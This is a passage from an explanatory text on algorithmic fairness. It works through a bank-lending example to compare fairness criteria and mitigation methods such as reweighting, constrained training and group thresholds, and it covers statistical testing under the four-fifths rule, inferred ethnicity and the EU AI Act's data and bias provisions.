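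A bank needs a fairness criterion that suits loans to women and men in its own country, not one that holds in every possible world, so Hedden's argument doesn't rule out requiring equal true positive rates there. It does mean that the bank has to point to something about its applicants' circumstances to show unfairness, because unequal rates alone don't prove it.

### What a parity constraint costs

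The coin case illustrates an argument that Hedden takes from Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They hold that a fair system treats marginal cases the same, so the least promising woman the bank approves should be as likely to repay as the least promising man. Error rates are a poor test of this because they also depend on people far above or below the threshold. If one group has more applicants near the threshold than another, the groups' error rates will differ even though the bank applies the same standard to both.

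Equalizing the true positive rates then means applying different standards to the two groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the bank has true positive rates of 75% in A and 56% in B. To raise B's rate to 75%, it would have to approve 150 of the 190 members of B who score 0.5. Half of these borrowers would default, and the 60 members of A with the same score would still be refused. Alternatively, the bank could lower A's rate to 56% by refusing 125 members of A who score 0.9, which wouldn't help anyone in B.

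The argument is persuasive if the scores are accurate, they predict the right outcome, and an error harms members of both groups equally. It is weaker if any of these conditions fails. Black and White patients faced the same threshold on the hospital score that predicted spending, but the Black patients who reached it were sicker than the White patients who did.

### Caring equally about errors

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. If a bat is found in a baby's house, a doctor may treat the baby for rabies, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have it, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. In both cases, the right action depends on how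 harmful a mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of people with the target outcome whom the system misses) between groups. In COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.8% to 28.0%) and 0.49 for white defendants (23.5% to 47.7%). It looks as if the court considers wrongly flagging a white defendant much worse than wrongly flagging a Black one. People would call a court unfair if it openly required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black ones.

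But Hellman regards an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness rather than unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. For example, at a threshold of 0.80, the bank weighs a default against a lost customer in the same way for everyone, yet its ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is 0.50 in group A and 0.10 in group B.

An unequal ratio is still a reason to investigate whether the data are biased, as arrest records can be, and whether the system is *compounding injustice*. Hellman uses this term for treating victims of a past wrong worse because of its effects. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for this reason may be predicting accurately, but it harms them further because of what somebody did to them. More accurate data wouldn't remove this injustice.

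Babic and Johnson King, in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, also tie fairness to the decision-maker. They argue that it depends on how much the decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, rather than on the groups' outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they too treat an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. An auditor can't directly observe how much a bank cares about each group, but can ask it to write down how much weight it gives each kind of error for each group and check that the threshold follows from those weights.

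The encyclopedia cites Robert Long's argument that fairness requires valuing the risk and cost of errors equally, so if an error costs one group more, that group should have a different threshold. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a member of group A €300, because other banks will lend, but costs a member of group B €1,500, because only a payday lender will. By the bank's earlier cost calculation, the break-even threshold is then 0.79 for A and 0.60 for B. Unlike a parity constraint, this approach sets thresholds from estimates of harm and doesn't require any particular relation between the groups' error rates. The estimates are its weak point, because a bank that wanted to favour one group could assign a higher cost to errors affecting that group.

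These views depend on calibration more than Hellman's distinction between belief and action suggests. If a score of 0.8 means a 90% chance of repayment for women and 80% for men, a bank that uses the same threshold for both holds women to a higher standard and no longer weighs errors equally. In a passage Hu quotes, Long similarly compares miscalibration to using "inappropriate decision thresholds".

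### What the decision does to people

The same error rates can give different groups grounds for complaint, depending on what happens to the people the system flags. If a higher-risk COMPAS rating leads to detention, Black defendants who would not reoffend bear more of the harm because their false positive rate is higher. If the court instead used the same scores to offer housing and job training, the extra false positives would no longer seem unfair to Black defendants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. The people with a complaint would be those who needed help and didn't get it. White defendants would then be worse off, because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones.

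| A positive prediction leads to… | A false positive means… | A false negative means… | The person's strongest complaint concerns… |
|---|---|---|---|
| detention before trial | needless jail | release, with the risk falling on others | false positives |
| housing and job training | help that was not needed | no help for someone who needed it | false negatives |
| a loan | a debt the borrower can't repay | no loan for someone who would repay | false negatives, and false positives if default is ruinous |

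The last column covers only the people the system scores. False negatives in detention decisions also affect possible victims of crime, and false positives in training decisions also affect taxpayers. Even an offer of help can harm people if it comes with a label such as "high risk" that employers or the police can see.

The same error can also harm one person more than another. Unnecessarily high bail inconveniences a defendant with savings but may keep a poor one in jail. Zhang (2022) argues more generally in *Affirmative Algorithms* that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice. A developer who sells a score without knowing how customers will use it therefore can't know which errors matter most. The developer can require calibration, but the customer has to set the requirement on errors.

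### Comparing matched people

Fabian Beigang has proposed a way to keep both equal error rates and predictive parity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, an auditor pairs people from the two groups who differ only in the protected trait, then applies the criteria to just the matched people.

To see why this can work, suppose that applicants in A and B with the same score are otherwise alike. The auditor can then match 250 pairs with a score of 0.9, 60 with 0.5, 120 with 0.3 and 60 with 0.1. Each matched group has 490 members, of whom 297 would repay. Because the matched groups have the same base rate and spread of scores, they have equal error rates and predictive parity at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, both groups have a true positive rate of 76%, and 90% of approved applicants in each group repay.

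But the matching leaves out 510 of the 1,000 applicants in each group, including half of the highest-scoring members of A and most of the lowest-scoring members of B. If people in B complain that discrimination has left so many of them with low scores, the matched comparison leaves out what they are complaining about.

The auditor also has to decide which features to match on. If a Black applicant has a lower income than a white one, the auditor could treat them as unlike cases and not pair them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object that lower income may be part of what it currently is to be Black in America, just as they argue that sex can't be separated from the social expectations that go with it. On their view, there may be no pair that differs only in race. An auditor can still test the narrower question of whether the bank treats applicants alike when they match on certain features,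 if the requirement lists those features.

### Looking beyond the decision

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the search for the right fairness formula starts from too narrow a question. *Formal* fairness requires a decision to treat people alike, given their features at that moment. A university that applies the same grade and test-score standards to every applicant can meet this requirement and still reproduce the inequality between the schools its applicants attended. *Substantive* fairness depends on whether the system reduces or deepens social hierarchies. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that feed into the decision and the harm to people who do badly in it.

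The impossibility theorems would be less important if B's repayment rate rose to A's, because the criteria would no longer have to conflict. They would also be less important if a refusal did little harm, because unequal error rates would then matter less.

The bank has to decide on today's applications, but base rates may take decades to converge. Until they do, somebody has to set a threshold, and doing so means choosing one set of error rates over another. Green's approach is better understood as a reason to add requirements than as a way to avoid that choice. For example, the bank could be required to send every refused applicant, within ten days, either an offer of a smaller loan or a list of the changes that would lead to approval. An auditor could check this without a fairness formula.

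Hedden comes surprisingly close to Green on this point. A congestion charge may burden poor drivers more than rich ones, and Hedden suggests keeping the charge and cutting poor people's taxes. Similarly, it may be better to leave an accurate algorithm alone and change the thresholds, the law or the conditions in which people live. Hedden admits that an algorithm's developers often can't change any of these. In that case, there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

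### Defending a choice

A team that has to defend its criterion to an auditor, or to the people it refuses, should be able to answer these questions:

1. Does the requirement apply to a score that others will use, or to a decision?
2. What happens to people the system wrongly selects and wrongly rejects, and is the harm the same in each group?
3. Why do the base rates differ? Possible reasons include biased records, past injustice and differences nobody objects to.
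4. Could better data reduce the errors in the group that suffers more of them?
5. Why does the requirement protect these groups and not others?
6. What could the organisation change besides the model and the threshold?

A bank might require its lending decisions to have similar true positive rates for women and men because a wrongful refusal harms someone who would have repaid. If the rate for women is lower because more of them have short credit histories, after years in which the accounts were in their husbands' names, the bank can begin by collecting other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments. This should help creditworthy women without lowering the standard for anyone.

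If a gap remains after that, the arguments support different decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel would keep the same threshold for everyone. Long would lower it for women if a wrongful refusal harms them more. Someone who accepts Hellman's point about compounding injustice might lower it even if a wrongful refusal harms women and men equally, because a lender shouldn't profit from the old rules about accounts. They could all agree on the bank's data and still disagree about how much of the harm from those rules the bank has a duty to put right.

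## Building a criterion into the model and what it costs

Once a bank has chosen a criterion, its developers can change the training data, the training procedure, or how the bank turns the model's scores into decisions. To compare these options, we return to the bank with a threshold of 0.5. It approves 560 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 440 of the 1,000 in group B, and 80% of its decisions are correct. Suppose the bank now wants equal selection rates.

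### Reweighting the training data

In 2012, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed giving each training example a weight that depends on its group and outcome, a method Amsterdam later used for its welfare screening model:

> weight(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the data this combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Repayers in A would make up 25% of the bank's data but actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, as does each defaulter in B. Defaulters in A and repayers in B each get 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. In effect, the model learns from data in which half of each group repays.

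This doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. If the model can use the group as a feature, its estimate for members of A who used to score 0.5 falls to 0.40, and its estimate for members of B with the same score rises to 0.60. The bank now refuses those 60 members of A, but nobody in B gains, because it was already approving the 190 members of B. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. If the model can't use the group, it estimates 0.55 for all of them, and the same people get loans as before.

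### Training under a constraint

Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published a method in 2018 that keeps adjusting the weights until the criterion holds. In simplified form, the learning algorithm minimises

> error rate + λ × (approval rate in A − approval rate in B)

where λ is the price of the gap. One wrong decision among 2,000 applicants adds 1/2,000 to the error rate, while approving one more member of A adds λ/1,000 to the second term. Approving a member of A therefore costs as much as 2λ errors, and approving a member of B saves as much. This is the same as ordinary training with a weight of 1 − 2λ on repayers in A and defaulters in B, and 1 + 2λ on everyone else. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can do this.

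The method trains a model, measures the gap, raises λ if A still has the higher approval rate or lowers it if B does, and trains again. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, in the same proportion as Kamiran and Calders's, and produce the same model. Just above λ = 0.2, the model also approves the 120 members of B who score 0.3, which brings B's approval rate to 56%, compared with 50% for A. No single model in the series has equal rates, so Agarwal's method returns a mixture of these two models, and the bank picks one at random for each applicant. On average, the mixture approves 50% of each group, and accuracy falls to 78.8%.

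A developer can also fix λ in advance and train once, which is called adding a penalty term. This is simpler but doesn't ensure that the gap falls within the tolerance.

### Setting thresholds by group

Hardt, Price and Srebro leave the model alone and choose a separate threshold for each group. Their method also needs a lottery in many cases. Suppose the bank uses its break-even threshold of 0.80 and wants equal error rates:

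| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, approving scores of 0.9 | 75% | 12.5% |
| B, approving scores of 0.9 | 56% | 4% |
| B, approving scores of 0.5 and above | 80% | 20% |

Neither threshold for B matches A. By choosing at random between B's two thresholds, the bank can reach any point on the straight line between them, but at a false positive rate of 12.5%, the true positive rate on that line is only 69%. The bank therefore has to make its decisions about A worse as well. This is why the bank's earlier system with equal error rates (about 67% and 11%) refused 56 members of A who scored 0.9.

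Lotteries make a system harder to audit. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) got different results from identical runs of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a software tool that sets thresholds by group, because it drew new random numbers each time. A bank that uses such a method should record the random seed, or nobody will be able to reproduce its decisions.

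### Whether the system must know the group

| Method | What the developer must control | Group needed for training or tuning? | Group needed for each decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Training data | Yes | No |
| Training under a constraint | Training procedure | Yes | No, but it helps |
| Thresholds by group | Only the use of the scores | Yes | Yes |

Separate thresholds for each group suit an organisation that buys its scores from a vendor, but they carry the most legal risk. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain that the American doctrine of disparate treatment covers decision-makers who explicitly consider protected characteristics, even to reduce a gap between groups. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans cut-off scores that differ by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

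Parity can reduce accuracy much more when the model can't use the group at decision time. If the bank's model can use only the four score levels, the most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to approve about a third of the applicants who score 0.1, because most of them belong to B. Nine in ten of these extra borrowers default, and accuracy falls to 73.7%, compared with 78.8% when the model can use the group. A real model has more features, but it may similarly favour people with features that are common in B, even if those features are unrelated to repayment.

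### How much accuracy it costs

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education, with up to three types of model in each. Two evaluations used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources. Under a constraint on selection rates, the gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 percentage points, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it had started below 5.

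| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 points | 71.4 points |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

Most of the failures at the top of the range come from how Narla measured the gap. It is the difference between the most and least favoured groups, however small, and the COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups with at least 30 test records, the constraint narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure is the random forest for student grades. It had almost memorised its training data, and the tool set its thresholds using those same records. With thresholds set on separate data, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

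The harm at the bottom of the range is limited. All three gaps that grew stayed below the 10 points that Narla treats as broadly acceptable, and one grew by only 0.1 points. Two of the three are gaps between types of business, not between people. It is still sensible to measure the gap before trying to fix it.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models each cut the gap by 96–97%, but gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and the random forest only 1.0. The losses were 7.1 to 13.3 points on the health care data and at most 3.5 on the COMPAS and census income data.

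These figures probably overstate how much the fairness constraint reduces performance, because the tool also chose thresholds to maximise *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to the two outcomes however rare one of them is. The original models used a preset threshold. On data from the lender Lending Club, gradient boosting had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97, but predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in each group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a model that maximised balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, which the study didn't include.

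In an earlier study, published in 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani examined public programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and reported that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was negligible in practice. They, too, adjusted scores after training, but because their programmes could help only a fixed number of people, they measured how many of the people selected needed help. Equalising true positive rates then mostly meant swapping people near the cut-off, whose scores were similar. A perfect model would also have equal true positive rates, whereas requiring equal selection rates would force it to make mistakes when base rates differ.

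Both results can therefore be right, and neither predicts what a particular bank will lose. The bank should also measure the loss for each group separately because, as Than points out, the loss from parity can look small in the total when the affected group is small. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a ten-point fall in accuracy for that group lowers overall accuracy by only half a point.

### Searching among equally accurate models

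Sometimes a developer can reduce a gap without losing accuracy. At a score of 0.5, the bank is right half the time whether it approves or refuses. It could approve or refuse everyone with that score in A, and decide separately for B, so there are four possible systems. All four are 80% accurate, but the gaps in selection rates between A and B are 6, 12, 25 and 31 percentage points.

Models with similar accuracy can make different predictions, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative exists for any model less accurate than the best possible one. A developer can look for alternatives by retraining with different random seeds or samples, then keep the model with the smallest gap between groups. The developer needs to know people's groups to compare the models, but the chosen model doesn't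 need that information to make decisions. American law may require firms to do this search.

Laufer and colleagues calculated when an equally useful model with no gap in selection rates must exist. If the bank measures usefulness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, its system scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. By their formula, some set of decisions with equal selection rates would match or beat any system that scores up to 0.8. One such set approves no defaulters and every repayer except 200 in A. But the bank could find that set only if it knew who would repay, so the theorem mainly rules out the defence that no better alternative could exist.

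They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, although a firm with full information about its population could efficiently get very close. They then tested simple searches, in which they compared up to 100 retrained models on one sample, picked the one with the smallest gap, and measured it on new data. On Adult, a widely used income data set, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate. The gap shrank by 1.7 points for logistic regression and by about 0.6 or 1.0 for random forests, depending on the search method. The random forests also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less useful. On German Credit, a much smaller data set with a small initial gap, no improvement was statistically significant.

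Even successful searches often missed the candidate with the smallest gap on new data. On the Adult dataset, the chosen decision tree had the smallest gap 73% of the time, and the chosen random forest did at most 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for having considered and rejected a model that later proves fairer.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, developed a rule for when a firm can stop training new models in search of a less discriminatory one. The firm takes an upper estimate of the chance that the next model will beat the best so far and multiplies it by the improvement it could expect. It stops when the result is worth less than the cost of training another model. The firm then has evidence, at a stated level of confidence, that further retraining wouldn't have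 been worthwhile.

In experiments by Hays and colleagues on income, employment and mortgage data, the most and least discriminatory models often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one reduced discrimination by only hundredths of a percentage point. A firm should expect to gain less than 20 points, because that is the difference between the best and worst of thousands of models, not between the best and a typical one. The researchers also trained on samples of 3,000 people, and expect less variation with the much larger data sets that lenders use. Retraining cost them about $0.00004 per model, so at that scale expense is not a good reason to avoid searching for a less discriminatory model.

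A gap that stays closed on new data from the same population can reopen when the population changes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested models whose training had removed information about the group. When the base rates changed, the gap in selection rates widened from 2 to 19 percentage points.

### Levelling down

The bank can reach equal selection rates in several ways if it knows each applicant's group:

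| Change to the original system | Approved in each group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 120 more members of B, who score 0.3 | 56% | 77.6% |
| Refuse 60 members of A who score 0.5, and approve 60 members of B who score 0.3 | 50% | 78.8% |
| Refuse 120 members of A, of whom 60 score 0.5 and 60 score 0.9 | 44% | 77.6% |

Software that maximises accuracy will choose the middle row. Refusing the 60 members of A doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't help anyone in B unless the bank has a limited amount to lend. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*: making the better-served group worse off when that isn't necessary to help the other. In their example of cancer screening, a hospital first catches more cancers among Black patients by lowering the threshold for calling them high-risk. If a gap between the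 groups remains, the hospital can satisfy the formula by missing more cancers among white patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rates. This is usually hidden because results are reported only as the difference between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods and reported results for each group separately. With reweighting, the true positive rate rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points in the worse-off group and fell by 5.8 in the better-off one. In the earlier studies of image and language models that the paper summarises, however, fairness methods often harmed the better-off group without helping the other.

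They also tried applying one method only to the worse-off group. This kept the method's gains, left the other group's results unchanged and barely affected overall accuracy. But the system then needs each person's group as an input for its decisions, which brings back the legal problem.

Levelling down has also happened under a legal settlement. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to show housing ads to an audience whose mix of sex and estimated race more closely matched that of the people eligible to see them. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's correction switched on for one ad in each pair. The correction brought the racial mismatch below 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. But corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching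 each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests of a hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad when the correction was on. The campaigns were small, at $20 per ad, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The settlement's wording allowed this. It set targets for the mix of *impressions* (the number of times an ad appears) but no minimum for how many people see the ad. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead and not letting the total number of impressions fall. In simulations reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), holding that total constant prevented levelling down and shifted the burden of fairness from users to the platform.

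For a bank, Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for every group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) instead adds a "no-harm" condition, under which no group may do worse than it did under the original model. The bank's requirement on women and men could combine a limit on the gap with a condition of this kind:

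> On the same test sample, the new system's true positive rates for women and men shall differ by no more than 3 percentage points, and neither rate shall be more than 1 percentage point below the old system's rate for the same group. In each group, at least 85% of approved applicants shall repay.

The old true positive rates were 73.0% for women and 80.8% for men. The new system would have to keep the men's rate at 79.8% or above, and so raise the women's rate to at least 76.8%. The requirement's last sentence is needed because a bank that approved everyone would have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, but would burden many people with debts they can't repay.

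A no-harm condition also protects any advantage the better-served group already has. That is reasonable for creditworthy men, who have done nothing to deserve a refusal. It would be harder to defend for a university with a fixed number of places, where admitting more women means admitting fewer men. The requirement would then have to specify how much one group may lose so that the other can gain.

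## Testing whether the requirement is met, and what the law asks

The bank's requirement now limits the gap between women's and men's rates and how far either rate may fall. An auditor checking it has records for a limited number of applicants and may not know which group each belongs to. Some laws require such checks but rarely specify what result counts as a pass.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical fairness requirement is the *four-fifths rule* in American employment practice (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Federal agencies compare the rates at which an employer selects members of each race, sex or ethnic group. If a group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the selection procedure puts the group at a disadvantage.

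The rule dates from August 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies issued it in guidelines printed in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The 80% figure is older. According to Dan Biddle, a consultant who has written a handbook on adverse impact, it came from a panel that advised California's fair employment agency in the early 1970s. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. The panel would also have liked a test of statistical significance, but thought it too complicated for enforcement staff.

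The EEOC explains in the question-and-answer document *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* that the rule is "not intended as a legal definition" but helps agencies concentrate on serious discrepancies. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people. For example, if an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the rates are 15% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.67 and women seem to be at a disadvantage. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rates would be 10% for men and 20% for women, and men would seem to be at a disadvantage.

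The rule compares only selection rates, so the lending system fails with a ratio of 44% / 56% = 0.786, even though its error rates are equal. The result can also depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 98% of men and 90% of women passes with a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

### What a sample can establish

If the requirement concerns only the 2,000 decisions the bank has already made, the ratio is exactly 0.786, with no sampling error. But an auditor usually wants to know how the system treats applicants in general, and another 2,000 applicants would produce a different ratio. A *95% interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 samples.

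For a ratio of selection rates, the usual method works with the natural logarithm. If a and b are the two groups' selection rates and n is the number of applicants in each group, then:

> standard error of ln(b / a) = √[(1 − a) / (a × n) + (1 − b) / (b × n)]

With 1,000 applicants in each group, this is 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.089, and e to the power of 0.089 is 1.093. The interval therefore runs from 0.786 / 1.093 to 0.786 × 1.093, or about 0.72 to 0.86. These are the intervals if the selection rates stay the same and only the number of applicants changes:

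| Applicants in each group | 95% interval for the ratio | Do the groups' rates differ? | Is the ratio below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.04 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1,000 | 0.72 to 0.86 | Yes | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.81 | Yes | Unclear |
| 25,000 | 0.772 to 0.7998 | Yes | Yes, just |

A thousand applicants per group are plenty to show that the bank approves A more often than B. Showing that the ratio is below 0.8 takes about 25 times as many, because 0.786 is so close to that limit. With very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a bank approved 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the difference would be significant, but the ratio would be 0.98 and few people would consider it serious.

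### Small and overlapping groups

Suppose an auditor divides applicants by sex, ethnicity and age into 20 subgroups of 50 people, and the system gives everyone the same 50% chance of approval. If the auditor fails any subgroup whose approval rate is below four fifths of 50%, a subgroup fails when the system approves fewer than 20 of its members. This happens by luck about 6% of the time, so there is about a 71% chance that at least one of the 20 subgroups fails.

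The four-fifths rule makes this worse because it compares every group with the most-selected one. By chance, the highest approval rate among the 20 subgroups will typically be about 63%, and four fifths of that is just over 50%. About half of the subgroups would then fail, although the system treats them all alike.

A real disparity can also go undetected when a group is small. If the bank's true approval rate is 35% for a subgroup of 50 people and 50% for everyone else, the true ratio is 0.70. But there is still a 27% chance that the bank will approve at least 20 of the 50, which would put the observed ratio at 0.8 or above.

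An auditor can reduce false alarms by listing the subgroups in advance, comparing each with all other applicants, and using wider intervals. With 20 comparisons, 99.75% intervals keep the chance of one or more false alarms to about 5%. But wider intervals make real disparities harder to detect, so the only way to reduce both kinds of error is to collect more data. For rare combinations of traits, a bank may have to pool several years of applications.

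### Writing the test into the requirement

A requirement also has to specify what happens when the interval includes the limit. Under one rule, the lending system fails only if the whole interval is below 0.8. Under another, it passes only if the whole interval is at or above 0.8. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the system passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

The first rule favors the bank when the data are uncertain, so the bank has a reason to collect little data, since a wide interval will nearly always include 0.8. The second favors applicants and gives the bank a reason to collect more, but a system that meets the limit can still fail. If the bank approves 50% of A and 45% of B, the true ratio is 0.9, and it needs about 1,260 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If it approves 42.5% of B, the true ratio is 0.85, and it needs about 5,000 in each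 group.

A requirement that follows the second rule might read:

> For applications decided between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the bank shall calculate the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's, with a 95% interval, from at least 1,300 applicants in each group. The lower end of the interval shall be at least 0.8. The bank shall repeat the test every six months, and on the first 1,300 applicants in each group after any change to the model, its features or the threshold. If a group has fewer than 1,300 applicants, the bank shall combine up to two years of data and publish the interval without a pass or fail result.

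The last sentence leaves small groups without a pass or fail, but a verdict that depends mostly on luck would be more misleading. Regular re-tests can catch a gap that reopens when the population changes, but they also create more opportunities for error. If a system's true ratio is just under 0.8, each test has about a 2.5% chance of passing it, so over ten tests the chance of at least one undeserved pass is about 22%. The requirement should therefore prevent a bank from retesting a failed system until it passes.

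### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't know their applicants' ethnicity, so auditors infer it. A common American method combines surnames with addresses. Suppose that, according to census figures, 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 60% to group A. Suppose also that the applicant lives in a district that contains 3% of all members of B but 1% of all members of A. From the surname alone, the odds that the applicant belongs to B are 40 to 60. The address triples those odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. This assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true.

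Even random errors in these inferences make a system look fairer than it is. If an auditor assigns the wrong group to 20% of the people in each group of the lending example, the people labelled A are 800 members of A and 200 of B. Their approval rate is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6%, while the rate for those labelled B is 46.4%. The ratio of the two groups' approval rates rises from 0.786 to 0.866, so the system passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this by dividing the measured gap of 7.2 percentage points by 1 − 2 × 0.2, which gives the true gap of 12 points.

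But the errors may not be random. Members of B who live in districts where most people belong to A are more likely to receive the wrong label, and they may also be richer than other members of B. Suppose the bank approves 160 of the 200 mislabelled members of B and 60 of the 200 mislabelled members of A. The measured rates are then 66% for A and 34% for B, and the ratio falls to 0.52. The same error rate can therefore make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

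A requirement that allows inferred traits should specify the inference method and have the auditor check it against a sample of applicants who have stated their own group. The auditor should calculate the method's error rates separately for approved and refused applicants. Asking all applicants to state their group is better, though those who refuse may differ from those who answer. In Europe, the law makes this information difficult to collect.

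### The European rules on data and bias

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on companies that develop or use *high-risk* AI systems, including systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a *deployer* uses it. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

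Article 10 of the AI Act (shown with this year's changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article doesn't specify a fairness formula, a tolerance or a sample size, so a provider could test for equal selection rates or equal error rates.

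To look for bias against an ethnic group, the provider needs to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits. Sex and age are not on that list, so the bank can compare women with men under the ordinary rules. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the stricter rules, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that they also cover data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait.

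The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
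2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth and fifth conditions protect applicants' privacy but make independent testing harder. Read literally, the fourth would stop a bank from giving its ethnicity records to an outside auditor. The auditor might then have to give the bank a program to run and trust the bank to use the right data. The fifth may leave the bank with nothing to compare when it re-tests its system, unless it keeps the group totals, which no longer identify anyone. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk,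 the article permits such testing but does not require it.

The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, so organisations can test their systems before the duties begin. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs its credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid these duties for years.

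### What the technical standards fix

The European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Such a standard could replace "appropriate measures" with specific steps, but the same limit on a gap between groups is unlikely to suit credit, recruitment and public benefits.

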